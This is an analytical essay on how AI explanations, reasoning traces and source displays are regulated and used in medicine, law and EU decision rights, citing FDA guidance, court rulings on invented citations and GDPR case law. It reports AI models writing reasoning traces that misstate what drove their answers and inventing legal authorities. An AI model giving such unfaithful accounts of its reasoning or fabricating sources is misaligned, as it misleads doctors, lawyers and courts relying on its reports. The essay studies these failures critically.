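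The agency's reasoning rests on automation bias. It distinguishes errors of commission, where someone follows bad advice, from errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the software didn't prompt them. It argues that urgency makes the bias worse because people have less time to consider other information.

That is plausible, but bad advice also misleads people who are not in an emergency, as it misled the trained physicians in the Pakistani trial. An assistant that gave its reasons and was meant for unhurried use could pass the FDA's test and still mislead doctors just as badly.

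The criterion is whether the software is intended to enable a review, not whether doctors carry one out. The agency says some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their design works. A developer could plant errors in the recommendations and count how many of them doctors catch with and without the explanation.

### Choosing a treatment for kidney failure

One of the FDA's examples of exempt software helps doctors treat end-stage kidney disease. It takes the patient's diagnosis, test results and demographics from the medical record and lists treatment options based on practice guidelines. It also identifies the guidelines and shows how the patient's information matches their criteria and whether any expected information is missing.

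In a similar hypothetical case, a specialist asks a language model which kind of dialysis would suit a 62-year-old man whose kidneys are failing. It suggests peritoneal dialysis, a treatment patients can do at home that uses the lining of the abdomen to filter the blood. The man had part of his bowel removed at another hospital ten years ago, but the surgical history in his record is blank. Such surgery can leave scar tissue that makes peritoneal dialysis difficult or impossible.

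The model's full trace starts with the patient's blood results and then covers his wish to keep working. It compares peritoneal dialysis with haemodialysis, in which a machine filters the blood, and includes conflicting points about his diabetes. On the second page, it states that scarring is unlikely because the record lists no operations. It then mentions that guidelines favour home treatment for patients who want independence. A specialist who reads every line can see that the model treated a blank field as evidence that the patient had never had surgery.

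According to the trace summary, peritoneal dialysis would let him keep working, and his results do not rule it out. The summary leaves out the trace's one-sentence remark about operations.

A third display matches the man's data to a guideline dated March 2025 (also invented). One row shows that he prefers home treatment, according to a clinic note from last month. Another shows that he can handle the equipment. The row for abdominal surgery reads "Not known: surgical history blank", so the specialist only needs to ask him whether he has had any.

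| What the FDA recommends | Full trace | Trace summary | Guideline display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use, users and patients | No | No | In the documentation |
| Inputs, and how good they must be | Mentions some inputs | Mentions fewer | Lists inputs with dates; quality requirements in the documentation |
| Plain account of the method | No | No | Names the guideline; the rest in the documentation |
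| Development data and test results | No | No | In the documentation |
| Dated sources | Perhaps a guideline recalled from memory | Perhaps its name | Yes, with a link |
| How the patient's data support the advice | At length, though perhaps not the real reasons | Briefly | One criterion at a time |
| Missing or unexpected data | Mentioned, but easy to overlook | Omitted here | Flagged |
| Most relevant information first | No | Usually | Yes |

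A trace can't reliably supply the first four rows, because they are mostly facts about the product. The model that writes the trace generally has no record of how the assistant performed when the company tested it on dialysis patients over 75. If the trace did include a figure, such as 95% accuracy, the specialist would have no reason to believe it without a supporting study. The company has to provide this information, and it can do so once, in documentation that accompanies any of the three displays.

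Some companies can't provide all the information needed for independent review. A firm that builds a kidney assistant on another company's model can test the finished product, but it may know little about the data used to train the model. Showing more of the model's reasoning doesn't provide that information.

A trace is most useful for showing how the patient's data led to the advice, but it may not show this faithfully. In the experiment by Lewis-Lim and colleagues, a retrained model's traces misstated how much its answers depended on glucose. The mammogram software in the guidance failed to disclose the same kind of information.

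The table in the guideline display can also be an after-the-fact explanation, if the model picks peritoneal dialysis first and then fills in the table to support it. The model might misread the record, too, and write that the man has had no surgery. The software can make misreading less likely by copying values from the record, with their dates, and having the model interpret only free text. A specialist can check an entry against the record much faster than she can check a page of argument.

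### What counts as the basis

The dialysis case raises the question of what the "basis" of a recommendation means, which the guidance leaves open. It could mean whatever produced the recommendation, or evidence that a doctor can use to judge whether the recommendation is right. The two are the same in traditional software that applies a guideline's rules, as in the agency's kidney example, but they can differ in a language model, where the stated reason for suggesting a treatment may not be the actual one.

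If "the basis" means whatever produced the recommendation, it's hard to see how an assistant whose advice comes straight from a language model could be sure of meeting the criterion, even with a trace. If it means the evidence for the recommendation, a good display of guidelines could meet the criterion even if the model reached its answer some other way. The second reading fits the purpose of the law better, since a doctor who can verify the evidence doesn't have to rely on the software. But displaying the evidence would not reveal that the model had copied another doctor's opinion from the record, as in the case of the boy with silver hair.

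The guidance doesn't settle this for language models. It mentions AI once, as a method that a company might have to summarise. According to Covington, it doesn't cover how AI products could meet the criteria or how the FDA will regulate chatbots for clinicians.

Developers can avoid this problem by having a language model hold the conversation while fixed rules produce the medical advice. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, describes a product called UpDoc as working this way. The FDA cleared UpDoc as a device in December 2025, for use under a clinician's supervision. Software with this design can display the rule it applied, and that rule is the actual reason for the advice. But someone has to write the rules first, so the software can't answer the open-ended questions that make language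 models attractive.

Another of the FDA's examples of exempt software, which ranks cancer drugs using a database of clinical studies, is a better model for questions that no single guideline answers. It describes how its makers selected the studies, summarises the strength of each one (such as the number of patients and whether it was randomised), and identifies those that most closely match the patient. An assistant that searches the medical literature could show much the same information, though doing this well takes more than adding links to a finished answer.

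### What clinicians read and skip

A display helps only if doctors look at it. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) watched 12 US clinicians use a language model on two difficult cases from real patient records. One case required choosing an antibiotic for a woman with a lung transplant, poor kidney function and a severe penicillin allergy, and the other involved a kidney transplant recipient in septic shock. Half the clinicians were fully qualified specialists and half were still in training, and all talked through their thinking as they worked.

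In 86% of the encounters, the clinicians used the model to look up facts such as doses and contraindications, not to help them weigh a decision. In 70%, they scanned the reply for a particular word, number or sign of approval instead of reading it all. One participant had settled on a plan before asking about the dose of vancomycin, an antibiotic. The model replied with several paragraphs that included its rationale and alternative treatments, but the participant scrolled to the dosing table and went back to the case. The participant described "looking for the part that tells me if what I'm doing is okay".

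These percentages come from about two dozen encounters, two for each of 12 people. Deciding whether someone had read or only scanned a reply also took some judgment. Five AI coders that classified the transcripts agreed only modestly beyond chance on this (a kappa of 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement), although their majority verdict matched the researcher's coding 95.8% of the time. But even if the true share were half as large, many explanations would go partly unread in sessions where clinicians knew that researchers were watching them.

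Doctors sometimes have good reason to scan an answer. One who has already chosen vancomycin and wants only the dose has little use for a discussion of alternatives. But if she has chosen the wrong drug, she may skip the paragraph containing the warning. In the dialysis case, a specialist already leaning towards peritoneal dialysis would find the word "suitable" and stop reading well before the remark about operations.

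Clinicians read the model's reply more critically when they had to put more into the question. For the last five participants, Rahdari and colleagues changed the procedure on the antibiotic case, and each had to write the kind of note doctors send to a specialist and give it to the model. These participants checked whether the reply had picked up the main problem, and one objected that an item on the model's list of steps wasn't really a step. Writing the note resembles judging a case before seeing the AI's answer, since doctors have to decide what matters. But these five were different people from the first seven and had more guidance throughout, so the note may not explain all of the change.

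The researchers also showed these five clinicians 14 designs for presenting a recommendation. They liked tables, cards and scores that put every factor in view at once, and diagrams of how the software had ruled options out. One said a diagram made it possible to trace the reasoning "instead of guessing how it got there". The clinicians did not use the model's long written explanations in the same way. This favours something like the guideline display over either a trace or a summary in prose.

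Two of the clinicians' preferences conflict with the FDA's advice. The agency suggests putting the key facts first and making more detail available, which in practice often means an extra click. The clinicians disliked opening panels and zooming in because they lost sight of the whole case. The agency also wants doctors to see what is uncertain, but the clinicians had little patience with uncertainty expressed as hedges or numbers. One did not know what to do with "a 63% confidence", and another just wanted to know whether a treatment was acceptable.

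A display can satisfy both wishes by expressing uncertainty as a suggested action. "Ask about abdominal surgery before choosing" takes no longer to read than a percentage, and it shows the specialist why the assistant is unsure. The suggestion should appear next to the recommendation, where someone scanning will see it.

Clinicians' preferences are still a weak guide to safety. Rahdari and colleagues did not measure whether any of the designs led to better decisions, and in Lim and colleagues' error-finding experiment, the most popular format was one of the worst for finding mistakes. Earlier research that Rahdari and colleagues cite similarly found that citations can increase clinicians' trust in language model tools such as OpenEvidence, which retrieves and summarises medical knowledge. Clinicians still complain about long answers and about how little they know of the training data.

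### The end of a federal disclosure rule

Until now, hospitals have had another source for some of the information a trace can't supply. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health record software, and hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool, such as a score for the risk of readmission, has had to give users access to 31 "source attributes". According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a post on a blog about AI in medicine, the attributes include who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, the data behind it and how well it performs.

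The FDA recommends putting much of this in a product's documentation. Users did not have to see it with every prediction. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), the software could display a plain-language description directly, let users click through to it, or link to it elsewhere.

ONC is now abolishing the requirement. In October 2026, it finalised a rule called HTI-5, which removes 14 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revises seven others. According to Nonalgorithmic, the source attributes and a related duty to manage the tools' risks end on 28 December 2026. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the rule itself, delays three of its amendments until 1 January 2027. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, also reports that the rule eliminates these "model cards".

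According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC's main reason was that clinicians rarely opened the descriptions while treating patients. ONC also argued that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and federal anti-discrimination rules.

The first point is probably true, and it fits what Rahdari and colleagues observed. But it isn't a good reason to abolish the disclosures, because a doctor on a night shift was never the best person to use them. Most public comments on the proposal opposed removing them, and some commenters argued that the disclosures were really for the teams who buy software and oversee its safety. A hospital committee can compare a tool's test data with its own patients once, before anyone uses the tool, so that hundreds of doctors don't have to try at the bedside.

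Relying on the FDA also leaves a gap. Software that meets the exemption's criteria is not a device, so the agency does not review it before sale. The exemption depends on independent review, which gives developers a reason to publish the information the FDA recommends, but the guidance isn't binding and no certification body will check whether they follow it. A hospital that wants the 31 attributes can require them in its contract, as Nonalgorithmic advises, and ask for updates whenever the model changes.

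A hospital can also learn about a tool by recording how often its staff overrule it. Nonalgorithmic describes figures from a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, so clinicians approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not. The AI wasn't necessarily wrong about those requests, since a cautious system might approve only the clear cases and pass the rest to people. But nobody could have worked out the 58% figure from the reasoning shown for a single request.

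### The FDA's questions about generative AI

The FDA has started to consider generative AI separately. On 18 August 2026, it released *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that asked for comments by 19 October. The paper is neither final nor draft guidance and does not change any policy. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports in *GenAI* that the agency received more than 500 comments.

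The paper proposes to judge a product's risk by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Innolitics reports that products for patients might rank as riskier because patients cannot check the output. Adding "talk to your doctor" to a firm instruction would not make it count as less directive. The agency would also consider how a long conversation might develop, since one that begins with general information can end in advice to change a dose.

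The FDA is considering a series of tests modelled on how medicine trains and licenses doctors. They would check whether a product expresses false confidence, misses a reason to refer the patient, or encourages automation bias. Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA would evaluate the final product that users see, so companies could have to test the display too. A kidney assistant that showed a trace summary might get a different result from one that showed a guideline table, even if both gave the same advice.

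Testing the advice alone wouldn't reveal such a difference. One method under consideration is to run an assistant in a hospital while hiding its output from the people providing care. This can show how often the assistant is right, but not whether its explanation helps a specialist notice a blank surgical history. To find that out, the company would need to have doctors use the display on realistic cases, including some where the assistant is wrong.

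The paper also suggests that companies such as OpenAI or Google could voluntarily give the FDA confidential information about their models, including the origin of the training data and known failures in healthcare. A company building a medical product on the model could then cite this file in its own application. According to Innolitics, the agency acknowledges that model companies have "limited incentive to disclose". Even if they took part, the information would reach the FDA and not the doctor, so it would help the agency review devices but would not help a product meet the exemption.

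None of this is likely to replace the January guidance soon. Covington (2026) expects formal guidance on generative AI could still be several steps away. Groups representing healthcare providers are asking the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. The groups argue that the companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. The exemption is instead based on the assumption that a doctor with the right information can check some software herself.

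## Legal assistants and the lawyer's duty to check

The FDA exempts some clinical software from its device rules only if a doctor can check the software's advice. Courts instead require lawyers to check whatever they file, no matter how much their software shows them. Because this duty binds the person who files the document, an assistant that shows only its conclusions does not violate it.

### Why the duty falls on the lawyer

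The leading English decision is the High Court's *Frederick Ayinde, R (on the application of) v London Borough of Haringey* (2025) (*Ayinde*), which dealt with two cases together. In the first, a barrister had cited five cases that do not exist in a claim about emergency housing. She denied using AI, and the court never established where the citations came from. In the second, a man suing Qatar National Bank for £89.4 million had done his own legal research, partly with AI, and his solicitor submitted it to the court without checking it. Of the 45 citations, 18 were to cases that do not exist. Many of the other 27 did not support the point they were cited for or did not contain the words quoted from them.

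The court held that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources, such as the official databases of statutes and judgments, before they advise a client or address a court. It compared this to a lawyer's responsibility for a trainee's work. The duty also applies to a lawyer who relies on someone else's AI research, as the solicitor did. The court did not ask lawyers to find out how a tool reached its answer.

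This makes sense because the grounds of a legal argument are mostly public. Whether a lawyer has described a statute correctly depends on its text, not on how she found it or how the model reasoned. Judges also have to rely on what lawyers tell them. They can't discipline software, but they can fine a lawyer or refer her to her regulator.

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) interprets the profession's model ethics rules as requiring US lawyers to have a reasonable understanding of what a generative AI tool can and cannot do, though they do not have to become experts in it. How much checking they must do depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts may not have to reread every contract it later summarises. The opinion is only advisory, and courts are stricter about citations, expecting lawyers to check every one.

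Courts care more about how a text was written when it is evidence. In October 2026, a working group of the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts of England and Wales, recommended that witnesses of fact declare that AI has not generated or influenced the substance of their statements. According to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026), the aim is to keep the evidence in the witness's own words. Expert witnesses would have to describe AI's part in their reports in enough detail for the other side to test it. But the group rejected a general duty on lawyers to declare AI use in their written arguments or name the tools they used, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. A judge can test a lawyer's argument by reading the authorities, but an expert's opinion is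 worth less if she did not form it herself.

The High Court also doubted that an AI tool can reliably check its own work. In an earlier tax case, a tribunal had advised people to ask AI tools for the specific paragraphs of a judgment, to tell the tools not to answer if unsure, and to ask about weaknesses in the case they were arguing. The High Court did not think the last two steps would materially reduce the risk. In *Mata v Avianca*, an American case from 2023, a court ordered a lawyer to produce the cases he had cited. Instead of looking them up, he asked ChatGPT to summarise them, and filed invented extracts from invented cases. A list of weaknesses can still help a lawyer think of objections, as two-sided explanations did for some lay readers, but it can't prove that a cited case exists.

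### Certificates and penalties

Some American courts now require formal certification that someone has checked a filing. From the start of 2027, the federal appeals court for the 10th Circuit will require lawyers and people without a lawyer to certify that a human has verified every authority and quotation they cite. Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, reports that the court can respond to violations by treating the affected argument as waived, striking the document or dismissing the appeal. It can also make the offender pay some of the other side's legal fees.

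Florida's Supreme Court issued a new rule in 2026 (Rabb, 2026, *Florida Supreme Court Posts New Rule on AI Hallucinations in Court Filings*). A lawyer's signature on a court document now counts as a statement that she has verified the authorities in it (State Bar of Wisconsin, *Ethics Watch*). The rule doesn't rely on a separate certificate. Connecticut's verification requirement covers evidence produced by AI as well as legal authorities, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*.

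Courts do not necessarily treat specialist legal software more leniently than general chatbots. One judge's order in the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, the *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* (2025), lists the legal assistant Harvey alongside ChatGPT and Gemini. Everyone who helped draft a filing must sign the certificate, and a person must have reviewed any AI-generated wording, even if someone edited it later.

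Lawyers sometimes need to check an assistant's work against the trial record as well as the case law. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT made up police testimony in a murder appeal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. A lawyer could have confirmed every precedent in the appeal document and still missed the false testimony, because only the trial record would reveal it.

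Lack of time is also a weak excuse for not checking citations. In a case described in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules by filing false AI-generated authorities. The judge fined two of them $3,000 each but did not fine the third, who had received the document at the last minute and still took responsibility for it. A lawyer in that position would benefit most from a display that lets them check a citation in seconds.

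A lawyer can truthfully certify that a case exists and that she has quoted it accurately, even if she has misunderstood what it decided.

### What legal products show

Makers of legal assistants compete partly on how easily lawyers can check the output. When Thomson Reuters launched CoCounsel Legal in August 2025, it promoted a research feature that draws up a multi-step plan and produces a report with links to Westlaw, the company's legal database. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI, which includes an assistant called Protégé, links citations to the company's database, where Shepard's signals show if a later court has overruled or criticised a case. Harvey shows lawyers the stages of its work and cites its sources, and under a 2025 agreement with LexisNexis it can draw on the same American case law and Shepard's signals. The companies revise these products often, so a firm should look at the current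 version before buying one.

All three companies have built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. So when a lawyer sees reasoning text from those developers' main models, it is at most a summary of the reasoning, or else an explanation the model wrote as part of its reply.

A plan and a record of steps are different from a trace, and they can be more useful to a lawyer. The model writes the plan before the research begins, so the lawyer can add a possible defence that the plan leaves out. The product's software can record the steps as they happen, including which searches the assistant ran and which judgments it opened, so the record doesn't depend on the model's own account. If the record shows that the assistant never opened a judgment it cites, the lawyer knows to read that one first.

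### One memo, checked three ways

Besides citing invented cases, the housing claim in *Ayinde* contained a subtler mistake. Under section 188(3) of the Housing Act 1996, a council "may" house someone while it reviews its decision on their application, but the barrister wrote that the Act requires it to. Section 188(1) does impose a duty, but at an earlier stage, while the council is still looking into the original application. The barrister later named a real case, *Kelly v Birmingham*, as the one she had meant to cite, then realised it concerned section 188(1).

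Suppose an assistant makes this mistake in a memo for a housing solicitor whose client has asked the council to review its refusal. The assistant writes that the council must house him until it decides, and cites *Kelly*. The case is real and the citation is accurate, so checking for invented cases would not reveal the mistake.

If the solicitor can read the trace, she might find an argument that the Act obliges councils to provide interim accommodation, that *Kelly* enforced this duty, and that her client needs interim accommodation. A housing specialist would notice that the model has merged two kinds of interim accommodation, but a solicitor who mostly handles divorces would probably find the argument convincing. The trace might also contain a remark that the model is citing *Kelly* from memory, which would be a useful warning to either of them.

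A link takes the lawyer to the judgment. She can see at once that the case exists, but has to read some of it to discover that it concerns a different duty. She may confirm the name and close the page without reading further. Links work much better against invented cases. In *Ayinde*, the reference number given for one of the false authorities belongs to a real judgment about a charity's business rates, so anyone who followed it would have known immediately that something was wrong.

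When the assistant quotes a passage, it puts the words it relies on next to its claim. If it quotes section 188(3), the solicitor reads that "the authority may secure that accommodation is available" and sees that the memo describes a power as a duty. This check takes a few seconds and requires little knowledge of housing law. But the software has to copy the passage from a database, because if the model writes it from memory, the quotation may be false, as many were in the bank case. A genuine passage can also mislead. A sentence in *Kelly* about the council's duty would seem to support the memo unless the assistant also showed enough surrounding text to identify the subsection.

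| Fault in a memo | Trace | Link to the judgment | Passage copied from the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Perhaps, if the model mentions that it is citing from memory | Yes, because the link fails or opens another case | Yes, because there is nothing to copy |
| The case is real but concerns another duty | If the reader knows the law | If she reads far enough | Usually, if the passage identifies the duty |
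| The statute says "may", not "must" | If the reader knows the law | Only if she also opens the statute | Yes, if it comes from the statute |
| The memo misquotes the case | Rarely | If she looks for the words | Yes |
| The memo omits an important case | Perhaps | No | No |

The last row matters for this client because a council has to use its discretion lawfully, so he may still have a good argument. The 1997 case *R v Camden, ex parte Mohammed* sets out what the council should consider, including the client's circumstances and the strength of his request for a review. Neither a link to *Kelly* nor a passage from it would show the solicitor that *Mohammed* is missing. A record of the assistant's searches might, if every search contained the word "duty" and none contained "discretion".

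### Whether sources prevent mistakes

Access to real sources does not stop an assistant from misreading them. Magesh and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put just over 200 questions to legal research tools in 2024. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support its claim, so the memo about *Kelly* would count. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without a legal database. The researchers made some questions difficult on purpose, including ones with a false premise, and the makers have since changed their products a great deal, so the percentages are no guide to today's tools. The study still shows that an answer can be wrong even when its link works.

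According to Henderson, the data consultant Damien Charlotin has found that court cases involving invented citations have decreased worldwide in 2026, which he attributes to greater awareness and better models. His count includes only the invented citations that somebody noticed, and a real case cited for the wrong point is harder to notice than one that doesn't exist. Even if an assistant got only 2% of its citations wrong, a brief with 20 citations would have a 33% chance of containing at least one error, assuming the errors were independent.

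In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), a randomised trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, 127 law students completed six legal tasks, some with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, some with Vincent AI, which retrieves sources from a legal database, and some without AI. Both tools improved the quality of the students' work on most tasks and made them considerably faster. The reasoning model improved the depth of their analysis more than Vincent AI did, but it also led to more invented material. Work done with Vincent AI contained about as much invented material as work done without AI.

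This suggests that retrieval protects against invented authorities better than reasoning does. The trial compared whole products, so it does not show that displaying sources works better than displaying reasoning. Vincent AI may have invented less because it drew on retrieved cases, even if students never opened a link. Current assistants also combine retrieval and reasoning, so a firm no longer has to choose between them.

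In the experiment reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) varied what 308 people saw as they answered questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. The effect of contradictions is a reason to leave them in a trace summary.

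Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, also found that information about sources can help people choose between answers. They showed online workers pairs of answers, one based on relevant documents and the other on weaker material or on the model's memory alone. Workers chose the one they trusted more, then chose again with added information about the answers' sources or coverage. They preferred the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons at first and in 165 with the added information.

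That is a large change, but the display made the choice easy because it labelled the weaker answer as having no traceable origin or as one that might have missed important points. Legal assistants rarely label their own answers this way, and they usually give a lawyer one answer rather than two. Only 21 people took part, six of them made 180 of the 300 comparisons, and the questions were not about law. Some workers judged sources by their appearance, and one wrote that an answer's "quoted sources look authoritative". A lawyer who judges a row of links by its appearance has not checked the sources.

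Sources are therefore most useful when they help the lawyer check a particular claim quickly. Showing the source passage beside each claim does this better than listing links at the end, because the lawyer can see which words are supposed to support which claim.

### People without a lawyer

The new American rules apply much the same duty to check to people who represent themselves, though many of them are unable to do it. In a 2023 tax case that the High Court describes, a Mrs Harber relied on nine tribunal decisions that did not exist. She asked how the tribunal could know that the tax authority's cases were genuine. It replied that the authority had supplied the full judgments, which were also available on public websites that she had not known about.

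A link would have helped Mrs Harber more than Mr Zzaman, the taxpayer in the case where the tribunal gave the advice about prompts. He used AI to help write his arguments, and the document cited real cases that did not support them. To find that out, he would have had to read the judgments and understand what each one decided. Quoted passages from them would have made this easier.

In *Moore v. City of Del City* (2025), a woman without a lawyer appealed to the 10th Circuit after her employment discrimination claim was dismissed. The court ruled against her because she had missed a deadline. As an alternative ground, it dismissed her appeal as a sanction for misusing generative AI. She would have lost anyway, but the same sanction could make another person lose a good case.

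English reformers have noticed the problem but not yet solved it. In its interim report, the Civil Justice Council's working group thought people without a lawyer would inevitably use AI, many without understanding the risks. Legal Futures' *CJC calls for declaration about AI use in drafting witness statements* quotes the group's suggestion that a declaration about AI use would at least alert the court. The final report left the matter for urgent further work because it fell outside the group's remit. *Birss eyes page limit for litigants in person to state their case* (Rose, 2026) reports that the group's chair, Sir Colin Birss, has separately suggested a strict page limit to help judges cope with claims drafted with AI. A limit would give judges less to check, but it wouldn't make the remaining pages more accurate.

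A full trace would give these users more legal argument that they can't assess, and a summary might only make them trust the answer more, as it did with the admission-test questions. An assistant could help them more by linking to a free official copy of each authority, quoting the relevant words, and explaining in plain language which court made the decision and whether it is binding. For a deadline, it should show the date it counted from and tell the user to confirm the deadline with the court or an advice service.

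No one really knows how well current assistants serve this group. *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"* (Jones, 2026) reports on a review that found the justice system measures whether AI makes it more efficient, but not whether AI helps people deal with their legal problems.

### Stored traces and privilege

If a firm keeps reasoning traces, an opponent may ask to see them. No published ruling appears to decide whether a trace is privileged, meaning that its owner can refuse to hand it over, so lawyers have to argue from decisions about users' prompts and the answers they received.

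In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), a federal judge in California protected from disclosure the prompts that lawyers had written to test ChatGPT before suing OpenAI, because their choice of questions revealed their thinking. The lawyers did have to disclose the prompts behind the examples in their complaint. Since a trace can repeat a lawyer's questions and her client's instructions, the same argument should protect a trace that an assistant generates while she prepares a case, unless she relies on it in court.

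People who use a chatbot on their own are in a weaker position. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal judge in New York refused to protect documents that a criminal defendant had made with Claude on his own initiative and later sent to his lawyers. But in *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), a federal court in Michigan protected a self-represented plaintiff's use of ChatGPT as preparation for her case. The two decisions may be consistent, because someone who represents herself is doing the work a lawyer would do. Neither decision settles how a higher court would treat a trace.

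Keeping records can also protect a lawyer. In *Ayinde*, a paralegal sent the council an email that played down the false citations. After privilege was waived, internal emails and notes showed that the barrister had drafted the email and the supervising solicitor had approved it, and the court cleared the paralegal of any fault. The barrister had deleted her list of cases on a senior colleague's advice, so she could not show where the citations had come from.

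A court will want to know whether a lawyer verified the citation. A trace of the model's reasoning can't show this, so a record of which judgments the assistant opened and who checked them is more useful. The record also reveals less about the client's strategy if an opponent obtains it. A firm can delete traces on a regular schedule, but it should stop once it expects a dispute in which they might matter, because deleting them then could amount to destroying evidence.

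The first serious demands for traces may well concern expert witnesses. If the Civil Justice Council's proposal becomes a rule, an expert who used AI will have to explain how it contributed to her report in enough detail for the other side to test her evidence. An engineer who asked an assistant why a bridge failed could describe her prompts and the calculations she checked. If her description seemed incomplete, the other side would have a reason to ask for the trace.

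## European rights to an explanation and to contest a decision

The other side in a lawsuit can ask how an expert used AI, and a judge can decide how much the expert has to disclose. When a public health authority refuses a patient a treatment, she isn't in court yet and has only the authority's letter to help her decide whether to appeal.

According to the contestability argument, people can challenge a decision only if someone tells them its grounds. They might then be able to show that the authority that made the decision got a fact wrong, overlooked something, or relied on something unlawful, such as their ethnicity. The European consumer federation BEUC makes this argument in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026). The Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), a government manual for companies, adds that people often need an explanation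 before they can claim compensation or take legal action.

This is a strong argument for telling people the grounds of a decision, but a weaker one for giving them the assistant's reasoning trace, because the official who made the decision may have had other reasons.

### Before the decision and after it

A clinician or judge who consults an assistant can still change the outcome. The main danger is that she accepts a wrong answer, so while deciding she needs to see what information is missing, which sources support the answer and where the assistant tends to fail.

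Once a decision has been made, the patient or litigant needs to know which facts counted, what part the software played, what would have changed the result and how to object. She may be better able to check these facts than anyone else. A patient who can't judge a sentence about liver enzymes can see at once that the authority has the wrong date for her operation. But a fluent justification could discourage her from making a good appeal, much as explanations led readers to accept wrong answers in the experiments.

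Litigants usually get reasons anyway, because judges write them. But the judgment may not mention that software chose the precedents, and litigants would need to know that to ask whether the software missed any.

### Data protection law and a €10 phone contract

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not cover decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A fully automated decision can use health data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public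 interest.

Article 15 gives people access to their personal data and, for these automated decisions, to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. When she asked for an explanation, the agency told her it had weighted certain data about her equally, but the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

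The Viennese court handling the case appointed an expert, who proposed that the agency disclose CK's data, the agency's formula, the value it gave her for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The agency would also give her a list of scores from the six months before and after her own so that she could check this information.

The CJEU instead held that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. She must be able to understand which of her data the agency used, however complex its calculations were. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. The national court could, however, accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result.

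The judgment does not deal with reasoning traces, but a long full trace seems unlikely to meet this standard by itself. Shorter explanations can also fail because of the words "actually applied". The court said that if the agency's real assessment differed from the one it described to CK, the agency had to explain how it reached the real one, so a clear account of a process that didn't produce the decision is not enough.

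The word "solely" is the biggest limit on this right, because a clinician usually makes the final decision. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, calls this a paradox, because the human oversight meant to protect patients may weaken their claim to an explanation.

The CJEU's earlier *SCHUFA* judgment helps somewhat. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, a score can itself be an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to contract with someone. The same reasoning might cover a doctor who approves whatever an assistant recommends. But *SCHUFA* concerned a credit agency that supplied scores to other companies, so a court might treat a hospital's own software differently. The patient would also have to show that her doctor gave the case little thought, which is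 difficult without the hospital's records.

### What the AI Act gives the person deciding

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks, and, where applicable, information that helps explain its output. These instructions resemble the documentation the FDA recommends for clinical software in the US, and a reasoning trace can't replace them.

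Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output and override them. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Awareness is a modest protection, since planted errors misled even the AI-trained physicians in the Pakistani trial.

The 2026 amendments also softened a separate duty to train staff. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires providers and deployers to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but not to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

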